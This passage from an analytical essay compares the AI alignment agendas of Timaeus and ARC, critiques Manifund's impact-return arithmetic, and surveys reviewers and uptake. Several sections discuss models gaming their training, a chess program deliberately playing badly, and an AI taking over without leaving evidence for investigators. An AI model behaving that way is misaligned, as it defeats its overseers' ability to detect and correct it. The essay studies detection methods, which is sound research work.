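Manifund makes the boldest claim about Timaeus's value. It wants donors to think more like investors in startups, and asks what its grantmakers' $143,000 would have earned if Timaeus had been a company. It counts $599,700 in donations in 2023 and compares them with the $160 million grant to Resolution. Because only some of Resolution came from Timaeus, it credits Timaeus with 20% of the grant:

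$$\frac{0.20 \times 160{,}000{,}000}{599{,}700} \approx 53.$$

At that rate the $143,000 would have become $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's regranting programme had spent in total. The multiplication is right, but the calculation also assumes that each year's donations were one funding round and that Timaeus sold the same amount of "impact equity", an imaginary share in its good results, every year.

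Even on those assumptions, 53 is the growth in the value of the whole organisation, and an early investor would earn less. Suppose Timaeus sold a fraction $f$ of itself each year. The 2023 donors would then own $f$ at first, but each later round would create new shares and dilute theirs. After the rounds of 2024, 2025 and 2026 they would own $f(1-f)^3$, so their return would be

$$53\,(1-f)^3.$$

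If $f$ is 20%, this is about 27, and the stake is worth $3.9 million. Manifund doesn't give a value for $f$. Its claim that this one grant would repay the whole regranting budget is true only if $f$ is below about 12%.

Other choices matter just as much, including whether to count the conditional part of Resolution's grant.

| Assumptions | Return | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's own | 53 | $7.6 million |
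| 20% sold each year, with dilution | 27 | $3.9 million |
| Counting only Resolution's guaranteed $108 million | 36 | $5.15 million |
| Dilution and guaranteed money only | 18 | $2.6 million |
| Half of the full grant credited to Timaeus, no dilution | 133 | $19 million |

Half is a defensible share, since Manifund says roughly half of the founding team came from Timaeus. By these measures, the grant still looks like an excellent investment, with a return of 18 to 133 times.

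The more serious problem is that the calculation measures money raised. A startup's valuation is also a forecast, but the company's later profits test it, and investors who paid too much lose money. A nonprofit's funding has no equivalent test. Resolution has yet to spend its grant, which is a cost of any future benefit, so counting the grant as the return assumes that the spending will be worthwhile. The "market price" also came from a single buyer. If Coefficient Giving had offered Resolution $16 million, Manifund's return would have been 5 instead of 53, even though Timaeus's discoveries would have been the same.

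Manifund's better argument is that its early money gave Timaeus a head start of a few months, which could matter a lot if the leading AI company is only about three months ahead of its rivals when it automates AI research. But if Timaeus would have existed anyway, the early donors deserve credit for those months, not for a fifth of Resolution.

### Outside reviewers

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, by the research consultancy Arb Research, is the broadest survey of the field, covering about 800 papers, posts and other links. Its compilers say they are specialists in almost none of the topics and spent about two hours on each entry. Coefficient Giving funded the review and much of Timaeus's work.

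Two hours is enough time to describe a research agenda, but not to do much more. Arb Research accurately summarises ARC's target as predicting a network's outputs at least as accurately as sampling does. But it adds that success should lead to alignment methods that people can read, which seems inconsistent with ARC's expectation that its explanations will be unreadable. The entry on Timaeus's field, *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, leaves the space for critiques blank, but this doesn't show that critics were satisfied, since Joar Skalse's criticism of singular learning theory had been public since 2023.

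The survey is more useful for showing how small these programmes are. It estimates that 10 to 50 researchers work full-time in Timaeus's field, and names only Hoogland. It estimates that more than 500 people work on what it calls iterative alignment, the routine adjustment of a model's outputs after its initial training.

Vanessa Kosoy's review of Timaeus's founding agenda is shorter and much better informed. She has her own mathematical programme, which Arb Research describes as an attempt at a theory of intelligent agents, both human and AI. She thought the two programmes might help each other, so she wasn't neutral, but few people were better placed to assess the mathematics. She called developmental interpretability one of the most interesting alignment agendas because it tried to understand deep learning directly, with a tool that seemed suited to the job.

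She doubted that phase transitions should be the central object of study and would have chosen generalisation instead. She also wanted to know how Bayesian learning relates to the way networks actually train, and what distinguishes neural networks from the other models that singular learning theory covers. She thought singular learning theory would become the theory of deep learning if it could answer both questions.

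Later work supports her view fairly well. Timaeus's most convincing experiment, on brackets, is about which of two solutions a network uses to generalise. Larsson's theorem on noisy gradient descent is a partial answer to her question about training. Cullen and colleagues made a small start on her question about architectures by deriving exact learning coefficients for one family of networks.

### Researchers with other bets

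Many interpretability researchers have written little about ARC or Timaeus but have chosen a different approach, which the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* calls pragmatic interpretability. They work on a concrete safety problem, such as detecting a hidden goal, using light tools like linear probes, and check their progress on simpler stand-in tasks. They don't try to reverse-engineer the whole network. The review lists Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind among them.

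This is a kind of judgement, since people who thought a complete explanation was within reach would have less reason to settle for probes. The camps overlap, though, and the same list includes Jacob Pfau, who went on to help found Resolution, and Sam Marks, who won a prize from ARC for work on latent knowledge. Christiano says he understands why researchers have turned to more pragmatic work, because both ARC's agenda and complete reverse-engineering are extremely hard. He thinks ARC's agenda is more likely to work than complete reverse-engineering.

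Paul Christiano's *Returning to ARC* challenges research like Timaeus's, although it doesn't mention the group. Christiano worries about "training-gaming", in which a model pursues whatever behaviour training is most likely to reinforce. Many researchers hope to avoid this by adjusting the data or some other detail of training to produce a better-behaved model. Christiano calls these approaches promising bets but says they are highly correlated, since they would all fail if very capable models gamed their training regardless of such details. He thinks ARC's methods would probably still work in that case, because ARC wants a loss function that directly measures how a model would behave in situations developers can't reproduce.

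Choosing training data to steer what a network learns, as Timaeus proposes, is one of the bets Christiano means. Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment is the best evidence for this approach, because it showed that what a network learns can depend heavily on details of the data. But their networks were far too simple to game anything, and Christiano worries about models capable enough to arrive at the same strategy from many starting points. Nobody has tested Timaeus's method on such a model.

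Another reader thought the two kinds of work might converge, and would have put ARC in the same category as research on generalisation. Christiano partly agreed, saying that ARC would need machine learning to describe the real world and would then have to care about how those descriptions generalise.

In his August 2026 debate with Irving, Yudkowsky was pessimistic about human institutions in general, so on his view Resolution would fail whichever mathematics it chose. According to gustaf's transcript, the two men discussed how Resolution expects to have an effect, then spent the rest of the 90 minutes mainly on scalable oversight. Scalable oversight is Irving's speciality and not Timaeus's, so the debate is a poor guide to what either man thinks of singular learning theory.

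Irving's decision to join Timaeus's leaders is some evidence of what he thinks of their work, but Reed (2026) describes Resolution as a portfolio of neglected research bets, so Irving could support that work without expecting it in particular to succeed. The field is also small enough that Tom Reed, who conducted the interview for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, used to work at the UK AI Security Institute, as Irving did.

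### Would an explanation say what counts as aligned?

A reader of *Returning to ARC* argued that even if ARC succeeded completely, its work might not tell anyone whether a model was aligned, because alignment depends not only on the model but also on what people asked for, what they meant, and what happened in the world as a result. A model that follows an instruction to the letter can be helpful in one setting and negligent in another, even if it does exactly the same thing in both.

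The commenter gives the example of an employee who departs from a manager's instructions. Deciding whether the employee acted as the manager intended requires knowing the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken about something, who else was affected, and whether the employee could have asked. One might add that a brain scan of the employee would reveal none of this. Similarly, a complete account of a network's computation can be summarised in endless ways, and the computation does not determine which summary matters to people.

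The commenter accepted that mechanistic explanations could give strong assurance on narrower questions, such as whether a system concealed information or took an irreversible step without confirmation. But someone must first choose those questions, and that choice involves human judgement and institutions.

Christiano came closest to answering this in a discussion of chess. A reader asked how an explanation that no human could read would reveal that a chess program had stopped trying to win. Christiano replied that developers would use the explanation to estimate how likely the program was to win from a given position, though the word "trying" would never appear in the explanation's output. If the program had decided to play badly in certain games, the estimate for those games would be lower, because the explanation would have to include whatever makes trying lead to winning.

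He would treat takeover the same way. Developers would ask, "What's the chance that something would look horribly wrong if I investigated this incident?" That probability should jump when a model starts trying to take over. The estimator predicts what a human investigator would conclude, so nobody has to define alignment in terms of the network's internals. The investigator can consider the purposes and circumstances that the commenter says are missing from the model.

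This works only if the investigator would notice, and a sufficiently capable model might take over without leaving anything to find. Christiano next suggests asking what people would find if they shut down all the AI and investigated at the most damning moment. He thinks reliable answers to questions like that would provide most of what people want from alignment, and that getting them would require solving its core difficulties. But he calls the approach "far from bulletproof". At some point, he says, ARC would have to do the philosophical work of referring to the causes of what people observe, as well as to the observations themselves. ARC's original example of the camera and the diamond raised the same problem.

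Winer proposes aiming for an AI that leaves hard questions to its users' future selves. With this target, no one has to write down everything people value, but the AI might manipulate what those future selves want.

The objection seems right about alignment in the broad sense, and it would apply to any technical method. It is weaker against ARC's case for working on takeover, because almost anyone could recognise a coup without a theory of human intentions, even though people may disagree about whether an assistant was too literal. An estimator that could predict obvious disasters would be extremely valuable even if it couldn't assess subtler cases.

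Timaeus's programme is more vulnerable than ARC's because its plan to shape a network through its data requires someone to decide which internal structure is good, whereas ARC needs only a way to score outcomes. Resolution acknowledges that singular learning theory can't settle which structure is good and expresses hope that scalable oversight will, so the value of Timaeus's work depends partly on a different field.

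Kosoy saw a more direct way to connect the theory to human values. People learn their behaviour, and she suggested that if human learning generalises much as a neural network's does, a good theory of generalisation might help to infer people's values from their behaviour. Nobody has done this, and it would take a much more general theory than the one Timaeus has.

### Who uses the work

ARC's definition of its first problem, latent knowledge, has been useful, and more researchers have taken up that problem than ARC's later methods. Arb Research names ten people who have worked on it, including Senthooran Rajamanoharan of Google DeepMind, and only Christiano is from ARC.

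The outside users of ARC's work on heuristic arguments and estimation without sampling are mainly a few theorists, contestants hoping to win a prize, and researchers who used one of ARC's methods as a baseline. One contestant wrote under *Returning to ARC* that they had since explained the 432-parameter AlgZoo network that ARC only partly understands. Their summary, written by Claude Fable, gives an accuracy of 0.953019 both from the weights and from sampling.

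That agreement is suspiciously good. With an accuracy of about 95%, sampling would need roughly 45 billion inputs to bring its typical error down to one in a million:

$$N \approx \frac{0.953 \times 0.047}{(10^{-6})^2} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{10}.$$

Unless the sample was enormous, the two figures probably came from the same inputs. If so, the method may have accounted for every mistake in one sample, which is interesting, but it wouldn't have independently predicted the network's accuracy. The contestant has offered to show ARC the code but has otherwise kept it private for fear of misuse, so other researchers can't yet check whether the inputs were the same.

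People can also easily credit ARC's theorists with the influence of its evaluations team, which became METR. Matolcsi calls METR the more famous of the two groups.

Timaeus has more academic uptake, but a list of papers can exaggerate it. *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* lists 12 outputs for 2025. Five have Hoogland or Murfet as an author. Of the other seven, one by Max Hennick and Matthias Dellago is about learning coefficients, and one by Ihor Kendiukhov reviews developmental interpretability. The titles of the remaining five are about how language models learn or generalise, and don't mention singular learning theory. People were studying training long before Timaeus existed, and these five papers would probably have appeared without it.

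Better evidence comes from groups that used the tools and reported the results, such as Ji and colleagues in Los Angeles and, less independently, Keenan's group in Melbourne. Arb Research also lists five people from Timaeus's papers among twelve researchers who work on tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, alongside Roger Grosse of Anthropic. Timaeus has evidently joined a line of research that AI companies care about, though this doesn't show that those companies use its version of the method.

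What both groups lack most is evidence that AI companies use their work. No developer has publicly reported using a learning coefficient to decide when to intervene in training, susceptibilities to choose a frontier model's data, or one of ARC's estimates to decide whether to release a model. Companies keep much of their work secret, and Arb Research used only public information, so some of this could be happening privately. Samuel Marks's move from ARC's prize contest to Anthropic shows one way ideas can reach a company without a public record. Christiano's seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board could be another, but ARC doesn't yet have a method that works on frontier models.
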